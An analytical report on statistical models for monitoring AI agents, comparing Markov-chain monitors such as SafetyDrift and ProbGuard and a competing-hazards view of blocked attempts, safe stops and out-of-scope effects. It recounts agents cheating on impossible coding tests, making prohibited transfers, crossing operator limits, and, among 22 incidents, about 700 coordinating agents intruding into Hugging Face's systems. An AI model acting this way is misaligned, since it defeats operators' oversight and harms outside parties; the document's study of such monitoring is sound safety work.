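The data come from Claude Sonnet, which worked through 40 tasks in a simulated environment, ten each in data handling, system administration, research and communication, and code debugging. This produced 357 runs totalling 2,947 steps. Fixed rules labelled 85% of the steps from the tool's name and the file's sensitivity, and a second model, Claude Haiku, labelled the rest.

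Dhodapkar and Pishori set aside 72 runs for testing and counted 2,375 transitions in the other 285. The chance of moving from mild to elevated, for example, is the number of times a run made that move divided by the number of transitions that started in mild. These chances form a transition matrix, with one row for each current level and one column for each level a step later.

| From | Safe | Mild | Elevated | Critical | Violated |
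|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 | – | – |
| Mild | – | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Elevated | – | – | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Critical | – | – | – | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Violated | – | – | – | – | 1.00 |

This is an absorbing Markov chain, meaning that a run can get from any state to an absorbing one. The useful quantity for a monitor is the finite-horizon risk, which is the chance of a violation within the next h steps. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) defines this risk in general as a function of everything the system has done so far. Under the Markov assumption, the risk is the entry in the present state's row and the violated state's column of the transition matrix raised to the power h.

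The multiplication carries shares of runs forward, as the three equations in the previous section did. For runs that start in mild, the rounded entries give:

| Steps later | Mild | Elevated | Critical | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.740 | 0.130 | 0.000 | 0.130 |
| 2 | 0.548 | 0.202 | 0.016 | 0.235 |
| 3 | 0.405 | 0.234 | 0.039 | 0.322 |
| 4 | 0.300 | 0.243 | 0.064 | 0.393 |
| 5 | 0.222 | 0.235 | 0.089 | 0.454 |

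The five-step risk is thus about 45%. The paper gives 46.3%, and rounding can account for the difference. Sampling error matters more. Each transition probability has a 95% interval, which for a move from mild to violated is 0.11 to 0.16. The five-step risk is 38% if all the probabilities take their most favourable values within these intervals, and 54% if they take their least favourable. Skurka and colleagues similarly build monitors that keep a range for each transition probability and act on the highest risk that the ranges allow.

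### An ending that the model leaves out

Dhodapkar and Pishori also calculate that a run in any state will eventually reach a violation with probability 1. In this standard calculation, Q is the part of the matrix that covers moves among the four levels below violated, and R is the column of one-step probabilities of a violation. The fundamental matrix N = (I − Q)⁻¹ gives the expected number of steps a run spends at each level, and N × R gives the probability of ending in violation. With the rounded entries, a run that starts in safe takes about 14 steps on average to reach a violation.

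But the probability had to be 1 whatever the agents did, because the chain has a single ending and every level leads to it. The states don't include task completion, which is a competing event. In the data, 171 of the 357 runs ended without a violation, and the average run lasted only 8.3 steps. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that real agents finish their tasks and stop, so they recommend the finite-horizon risk.

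However, the finite-horizon risk has the same gap. Suppose a run at the critical level has a 0.07 chance of a violation and a 0.07 chance of completing its task at each step. Half of such runs would eventually reach a violation, and 26% would do so within five steps, compared with 30% if completion were impossible. The published five-step figures therefore apply to runs that keep going for five more steps, and many runs stop sooner.

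Other recent models include a second ending. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits agent logs to a chain with success and failure as separate absorbing states. Its formula for the chance of success within d steps is

R(d) = e × (I − Qᵈ) × N × R₊

where e picks out the starting state and R₊ holds the one-step chances of success. Putting in the one-step chances of failure instead gives the cumulative incidence of failure. So far the evidence for the method comes from synthetic runs. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, give the agent a safe stop, an action that hands control to a human and ends the run. The safe stop is absorbing too, so their risk of harm within a fixed number of steps does not have to approach 1 as the horizon grows.

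### Why mild looks worse than critical

In Dhodapkar and Pishori's pooled matrix, the risk of a violation within five steps is 46.3% from the mild level and 29.5% from the critical level, even though the critical level is by definition closer to a violation. The mix of tasks explains this difference. Violations occurred in all 100 runs on research and communication and in 80 of 100 on data handling, but in only 4 of 90 on system administration and 2 of 67 on code debugging. Runs at the mild level came disproportionately from communication tasks, while runs at the critical level came from all four categories.

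This can reverse the order. In an invented example, communication tasks have a risk of 85% from mild and 97% from critical, and technical tasks have a risk of 2% from mild and 4% from critical. If half of the mild runs but only a quarter of the critical ones are communication tasks, the pooled risk is about 44% from mild and 27% from critical, even though critical is riskier in both kinds of task.

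Dhodapkar and Pishori report that higher levels do carry higher risks when each category has its own matrix. In communication tasks, the five-step risk was 85.1% from the mild state and 96.9% from the elevated state. In data handling, it was between 56% and 67% from every state, and in the two technical categories it stayed below 5%.

*Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) reports that coding agents' failed runs were between 14.0% and 111.9% longer than their successful ones, depending on the agent. But harder tasks led to longer runs whatever the outcome, so failed runs may be longer partly because agents fail more often on harder tasks.

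### What the monitor adds

The SafetyDrift monitor uses the matrices for the separate categories. At each step, it looks up the finite-horizon risk for the run's category and level and raises an alarm if the risk exceeds a threshold. Dhodapkar and Pishori compared it with a keyword filter and with Claude Haiku judging each action, on 72 test runs, 38 of which contained a violation.

| Monitor | Violations detected (95% interval) | False alarms (95% interval) |
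|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 94.7% (83–99) | 11.8% (5–27) |
| Keyword filter | 44.7% (30–60) | 55.9% (39–71) |
| Judge, current action only | 52.6% (37–68) | 38.2% (24–55) |
| Judge, with three recent actions | 57.9% (42–72) | 47.1% (31–63) |

The alarm came 3.7 steps before the violation on average, with a median of 4 and most values between 2 and 7. The paper gives no interval for the average. The comparison with the judge is uneven because the judge had to classify whether an action was itself a violation, while the monitor was given the task's category and only had to forecast.

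Dhodapkar and Pishori do not compare the monitor with a much simpler rule that flags every data-handling and communication task before it starts and never flags a technical one. They split the runs so that the test set kept the same mix of categories and outcomes. Their totals imply that the test set held about 36 violating and 4 safe runs from data handling and communication, and 2 violating and 30 safe runs from the technical categories. The simple rule would match the monitor's results, detecting 36 of 38 violations (94.7%) and raising false alarms in 4 of 34 safe runs (11.8%).

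Such a match is unsurprising given the category matrices. The best trade-off came with a threshold of about 0.4 to 0.5, which data-handling runs exceed from every state and technical runs never come near. So the risk levels may help to time the alarm, but they appear to contribute nothing to deciding whether to raise one. The intervals are also probably too narrow, because they assume that the runs are independent, although all 357 come from 40 tasks and many tasks probably appear in both the training and the test set.

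In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) learn state machines from twelve public collections of agent runs, with one state for each type of activity, and use them to predict whether a run will fail its task. At best, their predictor scores a failed run higher than a successful one 94% of the time. They also compare their monitor for unfinished runs with a trivial baseline that flags every run, and the monitor ranks coding runs better. This is a weak test, since the baseline doesn't rank runs at all, but a similar comparison would have been useful for SafetyDrift.

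### Warnings built into the definition

The warning time has a separate problem, because the same rules define the warning levels and the violation. A violation requires sensitive data or credentials, and a run that has touched either is already at least at the mild level. A warning level must therefore come before every violation, unless the agent reads the data and sends it in a single step. The 3.7 steps of warning largely measure how long the agents took between reading the data and sending it.

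A violation is only a proxy for harm. The labels depend on which tool an agent used, not on what it sent. An agent that removes every personal detail from a summary and emails it as instructed gets the same label as one that leaks the raw data. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may inflate the violation rate in communication tasks. In a task such as client correspondence, an agent may often be labelled as committing a violation simply for completing the task. The rules also don't account for the order of events. An agent that fetches a public web page, reads a sensitive file and then irreversibly deletes a local file meets the condition for a violation, even though no data have left the machine.

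A test of whether a warning state predicts harm should use harm labels assigned without the rules for the warning. *PASTABench* (2026), a benchmark for safety monitors, partly does this by marking the first clear sign of risk separately from the moment when harm occurs or becomes unavoidable. However, one model marks both points, and its instructions require the sign to come first, so here too every harmful run has a warning by construction.

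### Does the present level say enough?

A matrix of one-step transitions relies on the Markov assumption that a run's next level depends only on its present level. Dhodapkar and Pishori test this by predicting the next level. A model that uses only the present level is right 75.3% of the time. Adding the previous level raises accuracy to 81.6%, and adding the two previous levels raises it to 83.6%. A chi-squared test rejects the assumption (p < 0.001). They keep the simple model because a monitor that also used earlier levels had identical detection and false-alarm rates. But if the task category determines nearly every alarm, this test set could hardly have shown a difference.

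Pooling the task categories may cause some of the apparent memory. A run's earlier levels partly reveal what kind of task it is working on, which helps predict its next level. This is a simple case of frailty. Testing each category separately would show how much memory remains.

Next-level accuracy is also a poor measure of a risk model. In every row of the matrix, the most likely next level is the current one, so a model that picks the most likely level always predicts no change. When Dhodapkar and Pishori removed data exposure from the state, accuracy rose from 74.0% to 80.9%, even though the definition of a violation depends on data exposure. Their learning curve uses the same measure, which rises from 65.6% with 35 runs to 72.3% with 178 and levels off at around 74% with 357. They infer that about 200 runs are enough for the five-level matrix. That may be enough to predict the next level,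 but the technical categories had six violations in 157 runs, so their risks of "below 5%" are based on very few events.

Baheri and Wei use a more direct test. For each combination of state and action, they check whether the distribution of next states still depends on the previous state. In a simulated file system, their full set of states passed for all 15 combinations that had enough data to test. When they removed the record of whether the agent had obtained confirmation, 4 of 7 combinations failed. They stress that the test can rule out a set of states, but passing it doesn't prove the set adequate, because the test can't detect dependence on anything before the previous state.

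A one-step chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one, can fit the timing of outcomes even when the runs depend on earlier states too. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* describes 15 simulated collections of runs in which the next move depended on the last two states. The one-step chain passed a check on the distribution of times to success in all 15, but a direct comparison with a two-step model rejected it every time.

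### ProbGuard

ProbGuard, formerly called Pro2Guard, leaves the choice of states to someone who knows the application. In *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), a state is a list of answers to yes-or-no questions. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for more than ten minutes. An expert marks the unsafe combinations. From recorded runs, the program then estimates the chance of each transition as

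(nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ)

where nᵢⱼ is the number of moves from state i to state j, nᵢ is the number of all moves out of i, and kᵢ is the number of moves out of i that are possible at all. The added 1 prevents a possible move from getting a probability of zero merely because no recorded run made it.

While the agent runs, the monitor calculates the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state, and intervenes when this probability falls below a threshold. A higher threshold makes the monitor stricter. Because the horizon has no limit, the model needs a state in which a run can end safely. Without one, if an unsafe state could be reached from every other state, the probability of staying safe would be zero, for the same reason that every SafetyDrift run eventually reaches a violation.

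ProbGuard adds a countdown to the state for rules with deadlines, such as stopping within ten seconds of a yellow light. This neatly relaxes the Markov assumption, because the present state then includes the time since the light changed. The rest of the assumption remains untested, and Wang, Poskitt and colleagues list it as a threat to their results.

The monitor was tested on Apollo, an automated-driving system, in seven simulated scenarios that led to a collision or a traffic violation. In all seven, it gave a warning before the collision or violation. The tests also measured false alarms on safe drives.

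| Threshold | Average warning, shortest to longest by scenario | False alarms on safe drives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 to 15.84 seconds | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 to 23.02 seconds | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 to 38.66 seconds | 100% |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came from a setting that flagged every safe drive. At 0.3, the only setting without false alarms, the warning was shorter than a second in three of the seven scenarios. In one of these it was 0.01 seconds, less than the roughly 0.1 seconds the monitor takes to compute a risk.

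The estimates come from only 30 runs per scenario. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that formally guaranteeing the estimated risk to within 0.1 of the true value would take 185 to 1,016 runs in driving and at least 530 in household tasks. They present the small sample as a test of practical usefulness and do not claim to have certified the models.

The household tests used an agent based on GPT-4o mini. Without a monitor, 40.63% of its runs became unsafe and 59.38% completed the task. The monitor either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt. The table's last two columns compare each setting with the unmonitored agent.

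| Response and threshold | Unsafe | Completed | Unsafe outcomes avoided | Completions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop, 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 28% | 18% |
| Stop, 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 47% | 31% |
| Stop, 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 87% | 66% |
| Stop, 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 94% | 82% |
| Warn, 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 65% | 20% |

A monitor that could tell good runs from bad ones would avoid many unsafe outcomes while losing few completions. When ProbGuard stopped the agent, settings that avoided more unsafe outcomes also lost more completions. The strictest setting avoided 94% of unsafe outcomes but lost 82% of completions, so the predictions separated the two kinds of run only moderately well. If completed tasks matter, warning the agent worked much better than stopping it at the same threshold, because it preserved four fifths of the completions. That advantage comes from what the agent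 did after the warning, not from a more accurate forecast.

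## Blocked attempts and the ways a run can end

An agent blocked by a filter can finish its task by an approved route, report that the task is impossible, or keep trying until an attempt gets through. SafetyDrift's chain has a single ending, a violation, so it cannot represent the first two outcomes. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, a preprint by Mohamed Aly Bouke, gives each ending its own hazard and treats a blocked attempt as an intermediate event, after which the run continues.

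### Three endings and an event in between

Bouke calls every step of a run an attempt. For clarity, this report calls them steps and uses "attempt" only for an action aimed at something outside the scope the operator approved. The definition doesn't depend on intent, so an agent that mistakenly tries to reach a server outside that scope has made an attempt.

At each step, a run that is still going can end in one of three ways:

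- authorized completion, with chance s
- safe stopping, with chance g, when the agent declares the task infeasible or hands it to a human and takes no further action
- an out-of-scope effect, with chance e, when an action changes something outside the approved scope

Otherwise the run continues, sometimes after a blocked attempt. In the invented database run, the attempt at step 5 is blocked, and deleting live customer records would be an out-of-scope effect. A monitor changes the process only if it can halt runs, in which case it adds a fourth ending, with chance d. A run that uses up its budget of K steps without any of these endings is censored.

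All the endings are absorbing states. The out-of-scope effect is one because critical actions are often irreversible, so an agent that recognizes the problem afterwards cannot fix it by saying so. This reason comes from *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents know when not to act.

An out-of-scope effect requires an attempt that succeeds. By the ordinary rule for conditional probabilities,

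e = a × b

where a is the chance that a run still going makes an out-of-scope attempt at this step, and b is the chance that such an attempt has its effect. The chance of a blocked attempt is a × (1 − b). Suppose a log covers 1,000 steps, with 30 blocked attempts and 10 effects. Then a is 40/1,000 = 0.04, b is 10/40 = 0.25 and e is 0.01. A log that recorded only the effects would give the same e, but it would fit equally well with an agent that makes an attempt in 1% of steps and meets no resistance at all.

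Bouke warns against reading a as a property of the agent and b as a property of its environment. An agent's attempts depend on its tools and on earlier blocks, and the chance of success depends on which attempt it chooses. An operator who closes an easy route may therefore change a as well as b. In the general model, all the hazards may depend on the run's history, but the simple formulas below hold them constant, so in them a block does not affect anything that follows.

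### What a budget does to the risk

Let h = s + g + e + d be the chance that a run ends at a given step in any way. If the hazards are constant, the sum that gives the cumulative incidence of an out-of-scope effect within K steps simplifies to

F(K) = (e / h) × [1 − (1 − h)ᴷ]

The bracket is the chance that the run has ended by step K, and e/h is the share of endings that are out-of-scope effects.

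The risk within a fixed number of steps depends on the size of the hazards as well as the ratio of e to the others. Suppose two agents are each as likely to complete the task as to cause an out-of-scope effect, with g and d at zero. If the first agent has a 0.01 chance of each per step, its risk within ten steps is 0.5 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰) = 0.091 (Bouke prints 0.092). If the second has a 0.10 chance of each, its risk is 0.5 × (1 − 0.80¹⁰) = 0.446. Both risks would reach 0.5 given unlimited steps, but most of the first agent's runs are unfinished after ten.

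When a task cannot be completed within scope, s is zero and the long-run risk is e/(e + g + d). If the agent never stops and nobody stops it, an out-of-scope effect is certain to happen eventually. The table shows a made-up example of this with no monitor.

| Case | e | g | Risk within 10 steps | Risk with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.326 | 0.500 |
| Agent never stops | 0.05 | 0 | 0.401 | 1.000 |
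| Either a or b halved | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.180 | 0.333 |
| Stopping three times as likely | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.223 | 0.250 |

Within ten steps, blocking half of the attempts that would have succeeded helps more than tripling the chance that the agent stops. From 17 steps onwards, tripling the chance of stopping helps more. So operators of long-running agents should care more about whether the agents give up on impossible tasks than about blocking attempts.

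The formula can also be turned round to find the largest budget that keeps the risk within a tolerance ε:

K ≤ ln(1 − εh/e) / ln(1 − h)

A tolerance of 5% allows five steps for the slower of the two agents above and none for the faster one. If ε is at least e/h, no budget is too large. This bound holds only if the hazards stay the same when the budget changes. An agent that knows how many steps it has left may well behave differently near the end, in which case an estimate made with a budget of ten steps would be a poor guide to a budget of fifty.

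There is some evidence that stopping depends little on what an agent has found out. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) compares stopping among agents that had reached the same point in time but judged their evidence differently. For agents that had no help or only a budget cue, the upper limit of the 95% interval for the difference was below 0.06 in every model. If g hardly responds to evidence, it is a poor safeguard on an impossible task, even when the agent can recognize that the task is impossible.

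### Attempts in some runs, effects in others

Bouke re-expresses several published results in these terms. A quantity counts as identified if the published numbers determine it under a stated assumption, and as an interpretation if the numbers are only consistent with the proposed reading. The labels are useful, but the original study does not support some of them.

The best-known pair of figures comes from *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026). They gave two models a simulated bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer and a ban on splitting larger sums. When the prompts required some arithmetic, Llama 3.1 70B attempted a prohibited transfer in 82% of cases and completed one in 41%. Bouke treats these figures as a and a × b measured in the same runs, which would suggest that half of the attempts got through.

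But the figures come from separate runs. Yu and colleagues counted attempts in a version of the bank that blocked prohibited transfers and effects in a version that let them through. In the second version b should be 1, so 41/82 cannot be the chance that an attempt succeeds. The model evidently behaved differently in the two versions. In the one example they print, it attempted a single $2,000 transfer in the blocking version and made two $1,000 transfers in the other. That is odd, since they report identical observations and deterministic decoding, which ought to make the first call the same. The figures are best read as two run-level rates, 82% for attempts with blocking and 41% for effects without it.

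An earlier experiment by Ivanov, which Bouke also cites, counted both attempts and successes in the same runs. One model made a prohibited attempt in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in 3, so 13% of the runs with an attempt ended in an effect. The chance of success per attempt, b, is lower than this if some of those runs contained several attempts.

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran twelve coding agents under restrictions that companies commonly impose on networks, files and privileges. Under the strictest policy, 675 of 2,051 trials (33%) contained at least one blocked action. This figure doesn't give the chance of a block at each step. It also doesn't measure how often agents try to break rules, because nobody had told them the policy and they discovered each limit when a command failed.

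Davidovich and colleagues add that the extra failures under restriction were mainly time-outs and wrong solutions, with few early stops. Bouke takes this to mean that g was near zero after a block, but calls this an interpretation. That caution is justified because Davidovich and colleagues counted any failed run that ended unusually soon as an early stop, whatever the reason, and an agent could also stop safely after a long search.

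### When the limits drop out of the context

An experimenter can remove the ambiguity by fixing b in advance, as *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) in effect did. Its simulated agents had legitimate tasks in six areas, such as sorting a mailbox or preparing a software release, and an approved way of completing each. The experiment varied whether the agent's context still contained the operator's limits, whether a forbidden action was technically possible, and whether the task was urgent. Where the limits were missing, the full history had been replaced by a summary of progress that omitted them. Five models produced 1,200 runs, 300 for each row of the table.

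| Limits in the context | Forbidden action possible | Runs with an out-of-scope effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Present | No | 0% (0–1.3) |
| Present | Yes | 9.3% (6.5–13.2) |
| Missing | No | 0% (0–1.3) |
| Missing | Yes | 55.0% (49.3–60.5) |

The zeros follow from the design, because when no forbidden action is possible, b is 0 and no effect can occur, however inclined an agent is to try. Where the action was possible, nothing blocked it, so b is 1 and e equals a. The rise from 9.3% to 55.0% therefore reflects a change in a. As Bouke notes, both figures are cumulative incidences at each task's step limit. Calculating a hazard would also require the step at which each effect occurred.

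Bouke overstates the result by saying the effect appears only when the limits are missing and a forbidden action is possible. In 28 of 300 runs, the agent crossed a limit that it could still read. Urgency had a smaller effect. When the limits were missing and the action was possible, urgency raised the rate from 49.3% to 60.7%, but in one of the five models the rate was slightly lower with urgency.

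In ten further areas, with urgency always present, 62% of 250 runs had an out-of-scope effect when the limits were missing. When Ying and colleagues restored the limits and changed nothing else, none of 250 runs did. Bouke labels this drop an identified change in a, because the forbidden action stayed possible throughout. Rates with the limits missing ranged from 30% for one model to 92% for another. In a final comparison, the rate was 0% when the summary kept the limits and 87% when it omitted them. The 87% comes from 100 of the same runs, in the four areas with the highest rates, so it does not indicate a stronger effect than the 62%. The comparison adds 100 new runs with a faithful summary and no violations, which show that shortening the history was harmless in these tasks as long as the limits stayed in.

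The surrounding software had deleted the limits before the agents made forbidden attempts, so a high a in this experiment is not evidence of disobedience. The loss of the limits is a fault in the run's context, and it stays latent until a forbidden action becomes possible. With a record of when the summary dropped the limits, researchers could treat the loss as a state with a known onset and time the transition from it to failure.

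### Giving the agent a way to stop

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests of two existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written specification, which left the tasks with no legitimate solution. They told the agent to follow the specification, so any run that passed the tests had cheated. The cheating broke the specification but reached nothing outside the test environment, so it is an out-of-scope effect only in the loose sense that Bouke adopts. In the harder set of 349 tasks based on real software repositories, GPT-5 cheated in 54% of runs when two tests contradicted each other.

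The researchers then let the agent flag the task for a human, which ended the run immediately. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

The obvious explanation is that g rose, but the offer may also have lowered a by making the agent less inclined to cheat. Since s is zero on these tasks, a risk of 9% over a long run would require the agent to be about ten times as likely to flag the task as to cheat at any step. A lower a is plausible because, on a set of programming puzzles in the same paper, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under looser wording but 1% of the time when the prompt told it to stop and explain any flawed test. Bouke therefore classes the fall from 54% to 9% only as consistent with a higher g. Counts of the runs still going at each step, and of the flags and cheats among them, would separate the two explanations.

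Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but somewhat reduced performance on the original tasks. Bouke interprets this as driving b towards zero and regards it as identified by construction. Attributing the drop to b alone would be an overstatement, however, since an agent that cannot see a test has little to aim at, which would also lower a.

Allowing up to ten submissions, with feedback on failed tests, raised the average cheating rate across models from 33% to 38%. If each submission carried an independent 33% chance of cheating, the rate over ten submissions would be 98%, so the constant-hazard formula fails badly when submissions are the unit of exposure. Some models and tasks may be far more prone to cheating than others, so that cheating occurs early in the runs where it is most likely. Another possible reason is that agents with tools can run the tests themselves before they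 submit, so much of the relevant activity happens between submissions.

### Refusals that may not last

A safe stop ends the run only if the agent stays stopped. A user may press the agent to continue, or the surrounding software may call it again. Refusal is then a state the run can leave, as illness is in the reversible illness-death model.

Allowing stopped runs to resume raises the risk slightly over a few steps and much more over many. In the starting case of the earlier table, where e and g are both 0.05, giving a stopped run a 10% chance of resuming at each step raises the risk within ten steps from 0.326 to 0.343. With no limit on steps, the risk rises from 0.5 to 1.

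Bouke cites *HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) as evidence of such reversals. The benchmark has 889 questions that cannot be answered, for example because one link in a chain of facts rests on a false premise. Refusal here means recognizing that no answer is justified, not following a safety rule. Ten models attempted each question once without a search tool and once with up to eight searches. Depending on the model, 20.4% to 67.3% of the questions correctly refused without search had some other outcome with search. Of the questions not correctly refused without search, 4.2% to 16.9% were correctly refused with it.

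Bouke interprets the overturned refusals as runs in which further exposure reversed a stop. The comparison doesn't support this even as an interpretation, because it is between two separate runs of the same question, and no agent refused, searched and then changed its mind. Each model also had only one run per condition, so some of the changes may be ordinary variation between runs. A second set of runs without search would have measured that variation.

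Among search runs in which sufficient grounds for refusal had appeared, between 11.6% and 57.9% continued searching. Xie and colleagues also record a separate outcome for runs that used up their budget of eight searches. These censored runs made up 0.1% of runs for GPT-5.4 and 54.8% for Qwen3.6-27B. A benchmark that counted them as wrong answers would hide the fact that over half of Qwen's runs had not reached a decision.

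### Twenty-two incidents

Bouke also collected 22 publicly documented incidents, disclosed or reported between January 2025 and September 2026, in which an agent acted or tried to act outside its approved scope. Only one arose in ordinary deployment, while twelve arose in evaluations and six in internal tests. In the other three, agents reached public services from a training or evaluation environment. Twenty of the incidents had an effect outside the approved scope. The other two were designed experiments whose effects stayed in a sandbox.

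Six incidents involved tasks that the agent could not complete within scope. In four, the agent carried on. In another, an Anthropic research model stopped its attack after realizing that the system it had entered had nothing to do with its task. That stop came after the effect, so a statistical model that ends at the first effect cannot represent it. The sixth involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's assessment, as quoted by Bouke, it tried to abort through a command that a misconfiguration had disabled, and then "attempted to give up seven more times". Its tendency to stop was clearly above zero, but the realized g was zero because the software did not carry out the request. Bouke therefore gives attempted stops a separate symbol.

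Impossible tasks do not explain all 22 incidents, because three involved tasks that were feasible within scope. For nine others, the reports do not establish whether the task was feasible. Thirteen of the 22 reports state that the agent continued instead of stopping, and five do not mention stopping. In 19 incidents, an environment that should have been isolated had an open connection to the outside.

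That last figure suggests a high b, but we cannot estimate b from the incidents. An incident report usually exists because an attempt succeeded. The reports do not count earlier failed attempts, and runs in which every attempt failed seldom lead to a report. For the same reason, the 20 effects in 22 incidents do not mean that attempts succeed about 90% of the time.

Seven incidents involved several agents. If N agents work independently and each has a probability F of causing an out-of-scope effect, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − F)ᴺ. For 1,200 agents with F = 0.001, that chance is 70%. In the largest incident, an intrusion into Hugging Face's systems by OpenAI agents, about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board and about 700 took part in the intrusion. Agents that exchange messages are hardly independent, so the formula is at most a baseline for comparison in such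 a case.

The same incident yields the most striking number in the preprint. OpenAI's technical report, as Bouke quotes it, says that no model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The remaining 7% came from the other 700. Relative to their numbers, the unsolved tasks were therefore discussed

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) = 47

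times as often. The total number of discussed tasks cancels out, so the ratio is identified, provided that both percentages refer to the same 898 tasks.

The ratio compares shares of tasks, whereas a hazard ratio would require the number of steps agents spent on each kind of task. Runs on unsolved tasks presumably last longer, since they cannot end in success, which gives agents more opportunities to post. Suppose the chance that a task comes up on the board is 0.001 at every step for both kinds, but agents spend 5 steps on a solvable task and 100 on an unsolvable one. The ratio of shares would be about 19 even though the hazards are equal. Agents may also have joined discussions that others had started, and a task discussed once counts the same as one discussed a thousand times. Finally, the ratio measures discussion on an unapproved channel, not how much more often agents on unsolved tasks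 took part in the intrusion.

OpenAI's report also shows participation in the board rising with the models' reasoning effort, from about zero at the three lowest of seven settings to about 7% at the highest, according to Bouke's reading of a chart. A study of routine office work found no unauthorized tool calls in 840 runs at either low or maximal effort. Bouke reconciles the two results by supposing that the office tasks were feasible and that the software blocked the forbidden tools, so that b was zero. But the study's current version, *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents* (2026), describes queues that each contain one item the agent cannot complete within the rules. The agent has a forbidden tool that would complete the item, and a program records any use of it. The absence of violations therefore points to a very low a. The office agents could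 also set the impossible item aside and complete the rest, an approved way to finish that agents on an unsolvable security task may lack.

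## Faults that recur and spread between components

An arrow from faulted to normal lets the three-state model represent a fault that comes back, but the model becomes unwieldy when a system has hundreds of short faults. For example, the camera software in an automated vehicle may miss a car in one image, find it in the next and miss it again a second later. For such systems, reliability engineers usually count events. The event intensity is the rate at which events occur at a particular moment, given the system's history. It resembles a hazard, except that a system stays in the risk set after an event and can have another.

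The simplest model of this kind is a Poisson process. The number of events in any period has a Poisson distribution, and its mean is the intensity added up over the period. The intensity may rise or fall over time, but one event never makes another more likely. This assumption is doubtful when one component's output is the next one's input, because a car that the detector misses is also missing from what the next component receives.

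### Interruptions that become failures

Most faults come to nothing. Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, propose a formula for the ones that don't. They start from interruptive events, such as poor input data, an adversarial attack or an object unlike anything in the training data. Events of kind j arrive with intensity λⱼ, and each becomes a failure with probability pⱼ. With k kinds, the intensity of failures is

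λ(t) = λ₁(t) × p₁ + λ₂(t) × p₂ + … + λₖ(t) × pₖ

The arrival rates depend on conditions outside the system, while a logistic regression relates each probability to properties of the system itself, such as how well it recognizes unfamiliar objects.

Suppose a vehicle gets badly degraded camera images 2 times per 1,000 miles and meets an unfamiliar object 0.5 times per 1,000 miles. Degraded images lead to a failure in 2% of cases and unfamiliar objects in 20%. The table gives failures per 1,000 miles under these assumptions and after two possible changes.

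| Change | From degraded images | From unfamiliar objects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Unfamiliar objects half as likely to cause failure | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Degraded images five times as common | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Unfamiliar objects occur a quarter as often as degraded images but cause most of the failures at first. If the events form Poisson processes, the chance of driving 10,000 miles without a failure is exp(−1.4), or 25%, and the better handling of unfamiliar objects raises it to 41%. In the last row, the failure rate more than doubles although the software is unchanged. A company that moved its tests to a foggier city could see such a rise and wrongly blame its latest update.

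The formula has the same structure as Bouke's e = a × b, but with several kinds of event instead of one. It has a similar weakness, because outside conditions affect both factors. Thick fog, for example, makes degraded images more common and each one more likely to cause a failure. Fog can also hide an unfamiliar object, in which case the two kinds of event don't simply add up. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that environment, data and model interact, but leave modelling these interactions to later research. Their formula also assumes that an event becomes a failure at once or never does, so it can't show how long an operator has to intervene.

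### Faults that trigger other faults

The preprint *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models faults that spread from one component to the next. Its example is the perception system of an automated vehicle, which works in stages. A camera and a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, collect data. One module then looks for objects in the images and another in the lidar data. A third combines the results to locate each object.

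A primary fault arises in the module itself, such as when the detector misses a car in a clear image. A propagated fault comes from bad input, such as when the detector misses the car because the image is noisy. The preprint calls both errors. The log records when each module had a fault but not which kind, and bad input doesn't always cause a fault.

The model gives each module the intensity

λ(t) = λ⁰ + Σ αβ exp(−β(t − tⱼ))

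where λ⁰ is the constant rate of primary faults and the sum runs over all earlier faults, at times tⱼ, in the stage before. Each of these raises the intensity by αβ immediately, and the increase then fades at rate β. Added up over all later time, one upstream fault triggers α further faults on average. Every pair of connected modules has its own α and β. (The preprint first states the model without the factor β in front, which would make the average α/β, but its simulation and its estimation formulas use the version given here.)

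In the preprint's numerical test, two upstream modules each have 0.2 faults per unit of time. The downstream module has a primary rate of 0.5, and α and β are 0.3 for both connections. An upstream fault raises the downstream intensity from 0.5 to 0.59, and half of the increase is gone after 2.3 time units. In the long run, the downstream module has 0.5 + 2 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62 faults per unit of time. About 19% of these are propagated and would not occur if the upstream modules had no faults.

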